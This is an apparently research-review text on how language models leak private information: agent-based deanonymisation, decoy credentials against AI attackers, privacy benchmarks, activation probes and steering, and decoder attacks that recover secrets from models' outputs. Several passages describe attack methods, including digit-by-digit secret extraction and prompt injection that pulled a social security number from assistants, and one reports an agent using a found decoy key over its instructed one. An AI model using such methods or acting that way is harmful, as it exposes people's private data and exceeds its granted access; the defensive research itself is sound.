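Readers may still be able to work out personal facts from a text rated "harmless". Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 144 judgments from the same collection in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*. A trained classifier fully masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the indirect ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to infer 15 kinds of fact about everyone mentioned, such as occupation and nationality, and recovered about two-thirds of the facts available in the originals.

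When GPT-4.1 did the masking, Claude recovered only about a third of the facts. But the masked text was less useful, scoring 0.754 instead of 0.874 on a measure of readability, meaning and similarity to the original. The count of recovered facts somewhat overstates the danger, because learning that an applicant is a woman counts as much as learning her name.

Identifying someone does more harm, and models with web search are good at it. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, and removed the people's names. They tested masking on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified. Presidio masked the remaining names of people, places and organisations, which changed only 0.42% of the characters. The set-ups' average success rate at identifying the subject fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at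 least one set-up still identified the subject of 85.3% of the interviews.

Models identified people from ordinary wording, such as a role described alongside a project and a length of time. Wen and Li also trained a small model on records of the attacks to find such passages. Redacting the passages it found changed 2.64% of the characters and cut the average success rate to 35.1%. These rates would be lower for most people, because everyone in the study had a public web presence and the masking test used only interviews whose subjects models had already identified.

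The attackers' models also rated their own confidence. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker can use these ratings to throw out most of the wrong names without checking them.

Real interviews have the same weakness. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li identified 6 of 24 scientists from anonymised interviews published by Anthropic by matching the projects they described to their research papers. Linking anonymous records to people is much older than language models, but models have made it more effective. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues found that AI agents recovered 79.2% of identities from very sparse film-rating data, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

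### When a thief steals the list of flagged documents

Suppose a company runs a filter over 10,000 documents, of which 100 are sensitive. The filter flags 95% of the sensitive documents and 2% of the non-sensitive ones.

| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

This filter is only fairly good for the company, because staff have to review 293 documents, two-thirds of which are harmless, and five sensitive documents go unprotected.

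A thief who steals the list of flagged documents can read 293 documents instead of 10,000. At one a minute, that takes about five hours instead of 167, and it turns up 95 of the 100 sensitive documents. The filter's mistakes hardly matter to the thief, who wastes a little over three hours on false alarms and misses five sensitive documents. A better filter would make the list more valuable. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the list would shrink to about 105 documents, 95 of them sensitive.

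Privacy Filter's most detailed output contains the original text and a separate copy of every item it detected, labelled by category. A developer who saves that output collects the secrets the tool was supposed to remove in one file, and a thief who finds the file can read them without access to the original documents.

A log should record a document's internal number, the category and the action taken, but not the matched text. The company should guard the log as carefully as the most sensitive document it lists, and delete entries once reviewers have dealt with them. It should also avoid keeping scores, because a thief could use them to rank the 293 documents. Past decisions are harder to investigate without scores, but a small classifier is fast enough that the company can usually rerun it on the document.

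These precautions help when a thief can't copy all 10,000 documents, or can't do so without attracting attention, but they don't help much once the thief has copied them all and can run a classifier on them.

### Why false secrets make good bait

A decoy secret is a false item that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four traditional kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. If someone tries to log in with a decoy password, the system can alert the company at once.

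Decoys should work especially well against a thief who relies on a ranking. In the earlier example, a context holds 50 items, one of them valuable. If a defender adds a false password that looks just as valuable, a thief who picks one item at random takes the decoy about 2% of the time. If a model ranks the real secret and the decoy above everything else, in random order, a thief who takes the top item gets the decoy half the time. With three such decoys, that rises to three-quarters. A model that is better at finding valuable items is also more likely to pick a convincing decoy.

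Stealing a decoy may not raise an alarm. A false password exposes the thief only when the thief tries it. A false acquisition plan can stay on the thief's computer unnoticed unless the file contains something that contacts the company when opened.

Decoys can also protect the list of flagged documents. If the company adds seven false documents to the 293, each set to raise an alarm when someone opens it, a thief who opens 30 of the 300 at random has about a 53% chance of setting off an alarm.

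*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) puts decoy credentials in an AI agent's context. The software that runs the agent's tools holds the real credentials, and the model sees only the decoys. If an attacker used an email like EchoLeak's to request the model's most sensitive credential, the model could reveal only a decoy, and a monitor looking for that decoy could detect the leak.

### Tests against AI attackers

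Most of the large tests of decoys come from Tracebit, which sells them. Tracebit (2026) had ten leading models attack a purpose-built Amazon cloud account in 951 runs. In 95.9% of the runs in which an agent gained administrator control, a decoy alerted the defender before the agent's first critical action. The median alert came eight minutes before that action.

It isn't clear that ranking led the agents to the decoys. Tracebit gives nearly the opposite explanation, that agents try everything within reach because trying takes little effort, while a careful human might hesitate over a credential that looks too convenient. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying how valuable the decoys look. If agents try everything, this should not change how many of them the decoys catch.

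Agents don't always explore that widely. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a model with 9.7 billion parameters on a mock records service with several decoys and one real weakness, a page that leaked a working key. The model took the key and exported the records in six requests, without touching any of the decoys.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model under three conditions:

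| Leaking page | Sessions in which the model exported records | Sessions in which the system cut the model off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives out the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives out a false key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

When the decoy replaced the real key, the model nearly always took it. Removing the leak was enough to stop the theft, so the decoy served to identify the attacker. Both models were small, and stronger ones might search more widely or be more suspicious.

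Other decoys try to stop the attacker as well as raise an alarm. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes false secrets containing text that triggers an attacking model's safety refusals. Text about dangerous biology worked on Western models, and text about politically sensitive subjects worked on Chinese ones. In 152 runs with five models, the share of attacks that gained administrator control fell from 57% to 5%, and no attack succeeded without setting off an alert.

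Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that this works only on models with such safeguards, and he expects more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit has not tested models without these safeguards. Attackers could also try to filter out the trigger text before their model reads it, but the alert would still go off when the agent opened the secret.

Some decoys imitate a whole computer. *AgentSnare* leaves clues that lead an agent to a fake machine. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that no agent exploited the real target in 15 tasks, even with three attempts at each.

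### Can a capable model recognise a decoy?

A model that can tell which password matters most may also notice when one looks planted. Companies often use the same ready-made decoys, and *PHANTOM* tries to fix this by generating decoys that fit the organisation. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents skip machines they suspect are decoys. Tracebit says AI can help attackers get around its own tripwires.

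But suspicion can also hinder the attacker. According to Tracebit, telling agents that there might be decoys cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. An agent that avoids every credential that looks too good will also pass up some real ones. This is a vendor's result from a single test environment. An attacker could also tell the agent to accept the risk. Defenders would also want to know whether the few warned agents that succeeded had avoided setting off alarms.

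Decoys can also catch a company's own AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found a decoy key, used that instead and lost its access. This happened in a single run with a small model, but it undermines the old assumption that only intruders touch decoys. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute suspension used in the experiments.

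## Whether models encode privacy norms internally and act on them

A model may rate a fact as private and still disclose it. Since 2023, researchers have measured this gap by asking models whether a disclosure would be acceptable, then giving them a task in which they could disclose the same information. Some have also examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to see whether those of models that leak still distinguish proper disclosures from improper ones.

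### Early tests of judgment and conduct

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) introduced ConfAIde, a test with four tiers of increasing difficulty. In the first, a model rates how sensitive a type of information is, without knowing who will receive it. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with people's, where the maximum is 1. The second tier adds a recipient and a purpose. On a scale where lower numbers mean less willingness to share, GPT-4 rated a social security number −100 on its own and −25 when the recipient was an insurer, so its ratings responded to context.

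The third tier tests how models act. In each of 270 scenarios, someone tells a friend a secret, and the friend later meets a person who might benefit from hearing it. The model writes what the friend should say. When asked directly whether sharing the secret was acceptable, ChatGPT answered wrongly 4% of the time, but the replies it wrote for the friend leaked the secret in 93% of scenarios. GPT-4 answered wrongly 6% of the time and leaked the secret in 22% of scenarios.

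A scenario counts as a failure in the leakage figures if any of ten replies revealed the secret. A model that leaked in 23% of replies, independently each time, would fail about 93% of scenarios. ChatGPT therefore probably leaked in a smaller share of its replies than the headline figure suggests.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. In about half of ChatGPT's leaks, its reasoning mentioned the need for privacy. In another 38%, it wrongly assumed that the listener already knew the secret, which is a mistake about the facts of the story rather than about privacy norms.

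Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, ran a similar comparison on assistants that use email, calendars and notes. Each of the 493 cases records an assistant's work up to the point of sending a message. The model either judges whether sharing a certain item would be acceptable or writes the message.

| Model | Correct answers | Messages that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% |
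| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% |

Llama 3 8B gave the worst answers but leaked the least, partly because it was worse at completing the task. In some messages, it only told the recipient that the information would follow separately.

Both tests may overstate the models' judgment. The right answer to the direct question was always no, so a model that answered no every time would have scored 100%. The question also named the item whose disclosure was in doubt. A model writing an email from a set of records has to identify that item without being prompted, and may leak it without ever assessing whether to share it.

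### Current models

Newer models still overshare, often because the facts a task requires appear alongside private ones. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models stored memories about ten invented users, averaging 147 facts each, and about 46 tasks per user, such as applying for a loan. GPT-5 played three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy and labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate to share for each task. The researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed.

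| Model | Private facts revealed | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A fact counts as revealed if the model disclosed it in any of five attempts at any task where sharing it was unsuitable. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% after five attempts at each of the 40. A low rate of disclosure per message can therefore add up for someone who uses an assistant every day.

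The models usually shared information on the right subject but in too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed and 14.3% of those it didn't need. Stricter privacy prompts reduced the leaks, but GPT-5 then left out more necessary facts.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory test on later models. GPT-5.5 revealed 2.6% of private facts and shared 46.3% of necessary ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed 16.7% and shared 60.1%. But GPT-5.5 also produced the labels for this rerun, so its scores measure agreement with its own labels. Some of those labels are odd, such as the one that classed a job applicant's past violation involving medication records as necessary to share with a prospective employer.

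PrivacyLens has a similar problem. In one case, a patient asks the assistant to send a fertility clinic the details it needs, and the test labels those details as sensitive. When Tamber and colleagues reran the cases, GPT-5.5 leaked in 39.8% of them, more than GPT-4 did in 2024. This isn't good evidence that models have become worse, because the test includes labels like this one and a different model did the scoring.

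Their own test relies more on people. For invented scenarios in which current models had leaked information, 599 people marked leaks and omissions in pairs of messages. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then read those people's comments and scored new messages. The privacy rule in the table is one added instruction to consider the relationship between sender and recipient.

| Model | Leaked | Leaked with privacy rule | Omitted something needed | Omitted with privacy rule |
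|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.3% | 36.1% | 32.6% |

In one scenario, the user told Gemini to give the personnel director only the high-level reason for a worker's absence. Gemini wrote that the man had moved to a safehouse under police protection.

The same study may offer the best current evidence of a gap between models' judgment and their behaviour. When GPT-5.5 looked for leaks in finished messages, without seeing anyone's comments, its agreement with the researchers' own labels was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. The majority view of the human annotators scored 0.62. GPT-5.5 was about as good as that majority at spotting leaks, yet it leaked in nearly a quarter of its own messages. The comparison covers only 60 messages,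 but if it holds up, a model should be able to catch many of its own leaks by checking a draft before sending it.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) found that leading models also broke privacy norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of simulated office tasks. Pressure to finish the task seems to be one cause. In *GapLeak* (Cheong, 2026), websites asked agents for a detail that none of their permitted sources could supply. The agents often fetched it from a source they could reach but were not allowed to use, and they disclosed unauthorised data in about 37% of cases. Removing the gap between what the websites requested and what the permitted sources could supply cut disclosure by more than half.

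Training can improve conduct directly. Tamber and colleagues rewarded small models for writing messages that a judge preferred. The judge had first read people's comments on other messages for the same scenario. For Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, leaks fell from 56.1% to 28.6% and omissions from 53.4% to 51.2%. An older method, which penalises a model for writing strings on a forbidden list, cut leaks to 38.3% but raised omissions to 61.5%.

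### Looking for privacy in the activations

A model might leak private information because it cannot distinguish proper from improper disclosures, or because it can but doesn't use the distinction. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

The researchers used templates to write 500 pairs of scenarios, each pair about the same person and the same information. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression with a consulting specialist in one scenario and with friends at a dinner party in the other. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt and analysed them in two ways.

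A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the disclosure as proper if the total is high enough. The weights come from training on labelled examples.

The data for the principal component analysis were the differences between the activations for the two scenarios in each pair. The first component is the direction in which those differences vary most, the second captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The largest variation may not be related to privacy.

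The researchers then tested both methods on ConfAIde's second tier. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen proper disclosure above a randomly chosen improper one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Using one component gave 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Using three gave 0.77, and five or ten did slightly worse than three. The trained probe scored 0.84, although its training data came only from the researchers' own templates.

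Wang and colleagues conclude that models do not encode privacy as a single direction. The result from their linear probe counts against this, because the probe also uses a single direction, reducing the activations to one weighted total, and it did better than three components. The 0.43 shows that the most prominent difference between the paired scenarios was a poor guide to which one was proper, which is unsurprising because each pair changed both the recipient and the conditions of sharing.

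The probe scores a whole disclosure, including who receives the information and on what terms. A social security number could therefore get a different score when sent to an insurer than when sent to a journalist. These results are compatible with ranking items by sensitivity for a stated recipient, but they give little support to assigning each item a fixed confidentiality score for all contexts.

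A further experiment varied the information type, the recipient or the transmission principle (the condition under which information is shared) while holding the other two fixed. For example, the directions that perfectly separated five recipients were no better than chance at separating five information types. The researchers take this as evidence that models encode the three parameters independently.

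The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem that models encode privacy norms. The method chose its directions using all 500 examples for a parameter, then tested a classifier on parts of the same set. Activations contain thousands of numbers, enough to separate 500 examples into almost any five groups. Telling "a journalist" from "a family member" also requires only reading the prompt. A model can encode who the recipient is without encoding whether that person ought to have the information.

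### Leaks in role play

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour in 200 role-play scenarios. In one, a colleague has confided an eating disorder to the model's character, and someone at a team lunch asks why the colleague has been away so much. The model leaked in 42.5% of the scenarios, although the probe could distinguish proper from improper disclosures using the model's activations. Half of the scenarios called for sharing, so if only the other half could count as leaks, the model leaked in 85 of those 100.

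All four models also leaked in 23.7% to 38.5% of scenarios on ConfAIde's third tier. Wang and colleagues call this a "privacy awareness gap" and attribute the leaks to the models' failure to act on the privacy norms they encode.

### Steering a model towards privacy

If the activations contain a usable distinction, changing them should change what the model does. The researchers found one direction for each of the three parameters and added all three to the activations as the model wrote:

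h′ = h + s (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and h′ is the altered list that the model uses instead. The vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the directions for information type, recipient and transmission principle, each scaled to length 1, and s sets the strength of the change. The researchers applied the change at five layers and did not alter the model's weights.

On the paper's own role-play scenarios, leakage fell from 42.5% to 5% at a strength of 1, according to the main results table. Other tables give the lower figure as 0.5%, which fits the 98.8% reduction the paper reports. The next table shows leakage on two outside benchmarks at the same strength. One of them, PrivaCI-Bench, covers data handling that privacy laws prohibit. "One direction" means a single direction taken from the trained probe.

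| Model | ConfAIde, unsteered | ConfAIde, one direction | ConfAIde, three directions | PrivaCI-Bench, unsteered | PrivaCI-Bench, one direction | PrivaCI-Bench, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.1% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 64.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.5% | 39.3% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 54.6% | 1.9% | 10.7% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.7% | 76.7% | 43.3% | 22.5% | 73.3% | 19.3% |

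Three directions reduced leakage in every case but one, and the exception was large: Llama-2's leakage on ConfAIde nearly doubled.

The bigger problem is that Llama-3.1-8B also got much worse at tasks unrelated to privacy. On 200 ordinary instructions, its helpfulness fell from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.00, the lowest possible score, and so did its coherence and relevance. At half the strength, helpfulness was still only 1.04. Some of the privacy improvement may therefore be worthless, because a model that writes nonsense can't reveal private information.

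Incoherence probably doesn't explain the whole drop in leakage. The model was about as incoherent on ordinary instructions with one direction at full strength as with three at half strength, but it leaked in 21.9% of ConfAIde scenarios with one direction and 2.6% with three. The choice of directions therefore seems to have mattered, although the method is far from usable. The researchers call the loss of quality manageable and suggest tuning the strength of each direction separately, but they have not yet shown that this works.

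Steering along one parameter alone could increase leakage. Unsteered, Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 24.1% of ConfAIde scenarios. Steering at half strength raised this to 62.6% with only the recipient direction, 58.5% with only the information type and 53.3% with only the transmission principle. Each of these directions had lowered leakage on the study's own scenarios. Someone who can alter the model could therefore raise or lower leakage, though not very predictably.

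This matters little to an attacker like the one in EchoLeak, who can only supply text to a model that someone else runs. It also matters little to a thief who runs the model and can already read everything in its context. The more plausible danger is that a company unknowingly downloads a tampered model and connects it to its own files. Developers can also do similar damage by accident. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, such as being more helpful, can make it share stored memories where they don't belong.

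### Do the models know?

The claim that these models encode privacy norms depends on the probe. Each prompt asked the model to evaluate a practice and ended with "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is", so the next word would be the verdict. Because the probe read the model at that point, it may only have detected the answer the model was about to give, which would make it another way of collecting a stated rating.

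Wang and colleagues compare probe results from one set of prompts with leaks from another. In the team lunch role play, the model is not asked to judge whether sharing information is appropriate. To show that the model represented this distinction but did not act on it, one would have to run the probe during the role play and check the result just before each leak.

The near-perfect probe scores also come from the synthetic templates, where a classifier could sort many of the pairs using only phrases like "dinner party" and "casual conversation". The 0.84 on ConfAIde is more impressive because those scenarios came from elsewhere, but it is well short of perfect. The four models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and all of them are old as of late 2026.

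Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, answer part of the objection about timing. They read a model's activations while it handles a request, without telling the model to judge the request. The model acts as an assistant that holds someone's personal details and has rules about who may see them, and they use a probe on the activations to look for requests that seek an improper disclosure. The models tested include larger and newer ones, such as GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

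On single requests in an insurance setting, their probe on a version of Qwen 2.5 caught every improper request and raised no false alarms. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety model, also caught every improper request but wrongly flagged 75.7% of the proper ones. The probe's perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because the probe had probably seen nearly every wording in training. The test combined just 80 wordings with 200 personal profiles, and although the researchers kept each combination from appearing in both training and testing, the same wording could appear in both.

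They also found that the direction marking an improper request depends on the privacy setting. That fits the ConfAIde results better than it fits the idea of one built-in sensitivity scale. A company would therefore need to train probes for the settings in which it uses the model.

Such probes have a security advantage over stated ratings. Anyone who gets text into a model's context can ask it to rank secrets, but reading its activations requires access to the running model. Probes also add very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Das and Fioretto measured a delay of 0.055 milliseconds per request, compared with 381 for Llama Guard. A company that uses a closed model through the internet can't add a probe itself and would have to rely on the developer to do it.

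Information that can be read from a model's activations does not necessarily control what the model writes. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) reports a probe that identified the first digit of a secret PIN in Qwen3-8B's context with 97.8% accuracy, just as the model began to write. The probe had not seen those PINs in training, and the same method scored 13.5% with shuffled labels, close to the 10% expected by chance. But adding or removing the direction associated with holding a PIN had a large effect on leakage in only a few cases, and the average effect was about zero.

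## When marking a secret makes it easier to infer

Probes need access to a model's activations, which few outsiders have. But anyone who corresponds with an assistant can read its replies, which may contain clues to a secret the model never states. Some of these clues seem to come from the instruction to keep the secret. When a model avoids a number or a subject, someone who knows how it normally writes may notice the omission.

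### Recovering a number from random lists

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of 20 random numbers of the same length as the secret. They trained a decoder, a small language model, to predict the secret from the replies.

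An attacker can train such a decoder without knowing anyone's secret. The attacker puts made-up secrets into the same public model, collects its lists, and trains the decoder to match lists to secrets. Then they send the same requests to the assistant that holds a real secret.

The best attack on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered all four digits of 82% of four-digit secrets, compared with a one in 10,000 chance of guessing each correctly. The attacker asked for 100 random four-digit numbers and predicted the secret's first digit, then asked for 100 more that began with that digit, and so on. Fixed requests recovered 44% on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the digit-by-digit attack recovered only 23% on Gemini. The decoders detected no leakage from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast for secrets of four or more digits.

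These are best cases, because the researchers report results from the request and decoder that worked best on each model. They also report perfect recovery of two-digit secrets from Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the decoder's training data included all of those secrets and almost none of the four-digit secrets used in testing.

### How avoidance gives a number away

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to suppression, a model's systematic avoidance of the value it must protect. They measure it as

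suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(chance)

P(secret) is the share of the model's numbers of the protected number's length that match it, and P(chance) is what that share would be if the model chose evenly among all numbers of that length. The score is 1 if the model never writes the protected number and 0 if it writes it as often as chance would predict. Opus scored 0.63, so it wrote the protected number about 37% as often as chance would predict.

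Suppose a model is keeping the number 47 secret, and an attacker collects 1,000 two-digit numbers from it. If the model chose evenly among the 100 possibilities, each would appear about ten times, and the chance of any given number never appearing would be about one in 23,000. If the model avoided 47, its absence would therefore stand out. Real models favour some numbers, so a simple count could mislead, but a decoder trained on thousands of lists can allow for those preferences.

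With four digits, an attacker couldn't notice one missing number out of 10,000 in a list of 100. This is probably why working digit by digit helps. Once the attacker knows that the secret starts with 471, only ten candidates remain, and each should appear about ten times in a list of 100. The first digit is harder to explain, because a thousand four-digit numbers begin with 4. Leaving out one of them would hardly change the total, so the model must also be changing how often it lists other numbers.

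Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, mostly because of the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation was 0.50, which is uninformative with only three points, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 while suppressing slightly less.

Avoiding the secret number can't fully explain how models reveal it. In another test, the researchers gave models a one-digit secret and 178 prompts from real users, then deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder still identified Opus's secret 61.3% of the time, against 10% by chance. The best clue to GPT-5.4's secret was the length of its replies. The decoders had seen all ten possible secrets in training, but the replies depended on the secret in ways that a filter searching for the number would miss.

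### Stronger wording, clearer traces

The most awkward result for anyone deciding how to mark a secret concerns the wording of the instruction. The researchers trained a decoder for each model on lists written under one standard instruction, then tested it on lists written under four others. The terse version gave the secret and asked the model to keep it private. The longest was a formal confidentiality policy with four numbered obligations, including a ban on encoding the number or confirming guesses. The table shows the share of digits each decoder got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is 0.1.

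| Model | Formal policy | Secret placed last | Standard | Terse | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.643 | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.256 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.683 | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.656 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.142 | 0.231 | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.618 | 0.491 | 0.420 | 0.170 | 0.083 |
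| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.040 |

For Opus, the forceful policy made a previously unreadable secret fairly readable to the decoder. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording, because it almost never wrote the protected number, however casual the instruction. Flash-Lite leaked most under the formal policy but showed no steady trend across the other policies.

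The low scores are less certain than the high ones. Each test used only ten secrets that the decoder had not seen, and a decoder trained on lists from the terse instruction might have found traces that this one missed. But a mismatch between training and testing can't explain why more leaked under the formal policy than under the wording the decoder had trained on. The researchers also measured suppression directly and found almost none in Opus under the casual wordings. It is less clear which part of the policy caused the extra leakage, because the policy was longer and more specific as well as more forceful.

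Fairoze and colleagues say the attack needs an instruction to protect a particular value, because a general request to be discreet gives the model no single number to avoid. They tested this by putting other numbers of the same length in the context without an instruction to protect them. In the simplest version, the decoder recovered Opus's protected two-digit number 37.9% of the time and the other numbers 0.7% of the time, which is about chance.

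The secret was often harder to recover when the context contained more information. When the number was one line in a memory file, among six other numbers in a biography, recovery fell to 2.9% for Opus and from 48.8% to 1.1% for GPT-5.4, but stayed at about 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit numbers, recovery in these tests never exceeded 2.3%. That is far above the 0.01% expected by chance but far below the headline figure of 82%, which is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would get from an ordinary assistant.

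Facts can also leave traces in a model's writing when nobody has marked them individually. The researchers trained a decoder to tell from Opus's emails which facts about one invented user had been in Opus's context. The user came from CIMemories, the memory test described earlier. The decoder detected 63.8% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported about 32% of those that weren't. From one email about productivity at work, it detected a note about two books on adoption, which the email never mentioned.

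An attacker who can inject instructions can extract a secret more directly. In a test on personal assistants, prompt injection extracted a full nine-digit social security number from Opus in 52 of 70 trials and from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29 of 70. Neither model had disclosed the number when asked for it directly.

### Secret words in stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) ran a comparable test with words instead of numbers. A model received a secret word, such as "violin", and wrote a short story. The same model, with no special training, then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one whose secret word was "violin". Random guessing would be right half the time.

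No story contained its secret word, but many revealed it through their subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose secret word was "violin", wrote about someone finding an old stringed instrument and its bow. The table shows the share of correct matches when models received only the word, the word with an order not to mention or hint at it, or the word with an order to avoid every theme or image connected with it.

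| Writer | Word only | "Do not reveal" | "Actively hide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 | 97–100% | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Here the ordinary secrecy instruction helped. It cut correct matches by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by far more for GPT-5.4, but made no difference for Opus.

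Scores well below 50% also leak the secret. If the reader picks the wrong story 75% of the time, an attacker can pick the other story and be right 75% of the time. When told to hide the theme, most models wrote stories so far from the secret word that the reader chose the other story. To hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. Sonnet set at least ten of its 15 "actively hide" stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse".

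To use this, an attacker has to know that the model is avoiding its secret. When Holtzman and West told the reader to look for subjects the writer had avoided, the reader's score rose to 59.5% on Opus's stories but stayed below 50% on the other four models' stories in the table. The reader also needs a word to test. In another version of the test, it was given no candidates and had to name the secret word within 20 guesses. There, the stronger instruction, which ordered the writer to hide the theme, cut the reader's successes from 45 of 210 to 2 of 210, counting two additional models.

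Holtzman and West also tried decoy words. They told the model to focus on another word instead of the secret and to mention neither. The decoy is only meant to draw the writing away from the secret, and it raises no alarm, unlike the false credentials that companies plant to catch intruders. With Llama, correct matches for the real word fell to 51%, about chance, while the reader matched the decoy 71% of the time. With DeepSeek and Opus, matches for the real word fell by 16 to 19 points. The decoy did not help with Sonnet. These results are promising for single words in stories, but Holtzman and West did not test decoys on realistic secrets, and nobody knows what a suitable decoy for an acquisition plan would be.

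### How both results can be right

Holtzman and West compare a secrecy instruction with no instruction, while Fairoze and colleagues compare forceful instructions with mild ones. So adding a mild instruction could reduce leakage, and making it more forceful could then increase it.

GPT-5.4's stories follow that pattern. With no instruction, it wrote towards the secret word, and the reader was right 99% of the time. With a moderate instruction, its stories were close to neutral, and the reader was right 41.9% of the time. With a strong instruction, it wrote away from the word so consistently that reversing the reader's choice would give the right answer 91% of the time. Opus fits the pattern less neatly, because the moderate instruction had no effect on its stories.

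Secret numbers and secret themes also leak differently. A list of random two-digit numbers draws on only 100 possibilities, so a missing one can stand out. A story leaves out nearly every word in the language, so the absence of violins reveals very little unless the reader already suspects "violin". A theme is much easier to notice when the model writes towards it, and a moderate instruction reduces this kind of leak.

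The readers also differed in training. The decoder had trained on thousands of examples from the model under attack, so it could infer a secret as easily from text that avoided it as from text that imitated it. Holtzman and West's reader had no such training and mostly looked for text that resembled the secret. A decoder trained on thousands of stories might recover much more from the "actively hide" condition, but Holtzman and West did not train one.

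The difference between numbers and words is not the whole explanation, because another study of numbers found that stronger wording helped. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, the small open model Qwen3-8B held a four-digit PIN and wrote lists of ten random even numbers. From a single list, the attack had to tell which of four PINs the model held, or whether it held none, so chance was 20%. Accuracy fell as the instruction became stricter:

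| Instruction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Do not reveal the password | 79.2% |
| Do not let it affect the numbers | 60.0% |
| Act as if there is no password | 50.4% |
| The output will be audited for leakage | 44.0% |

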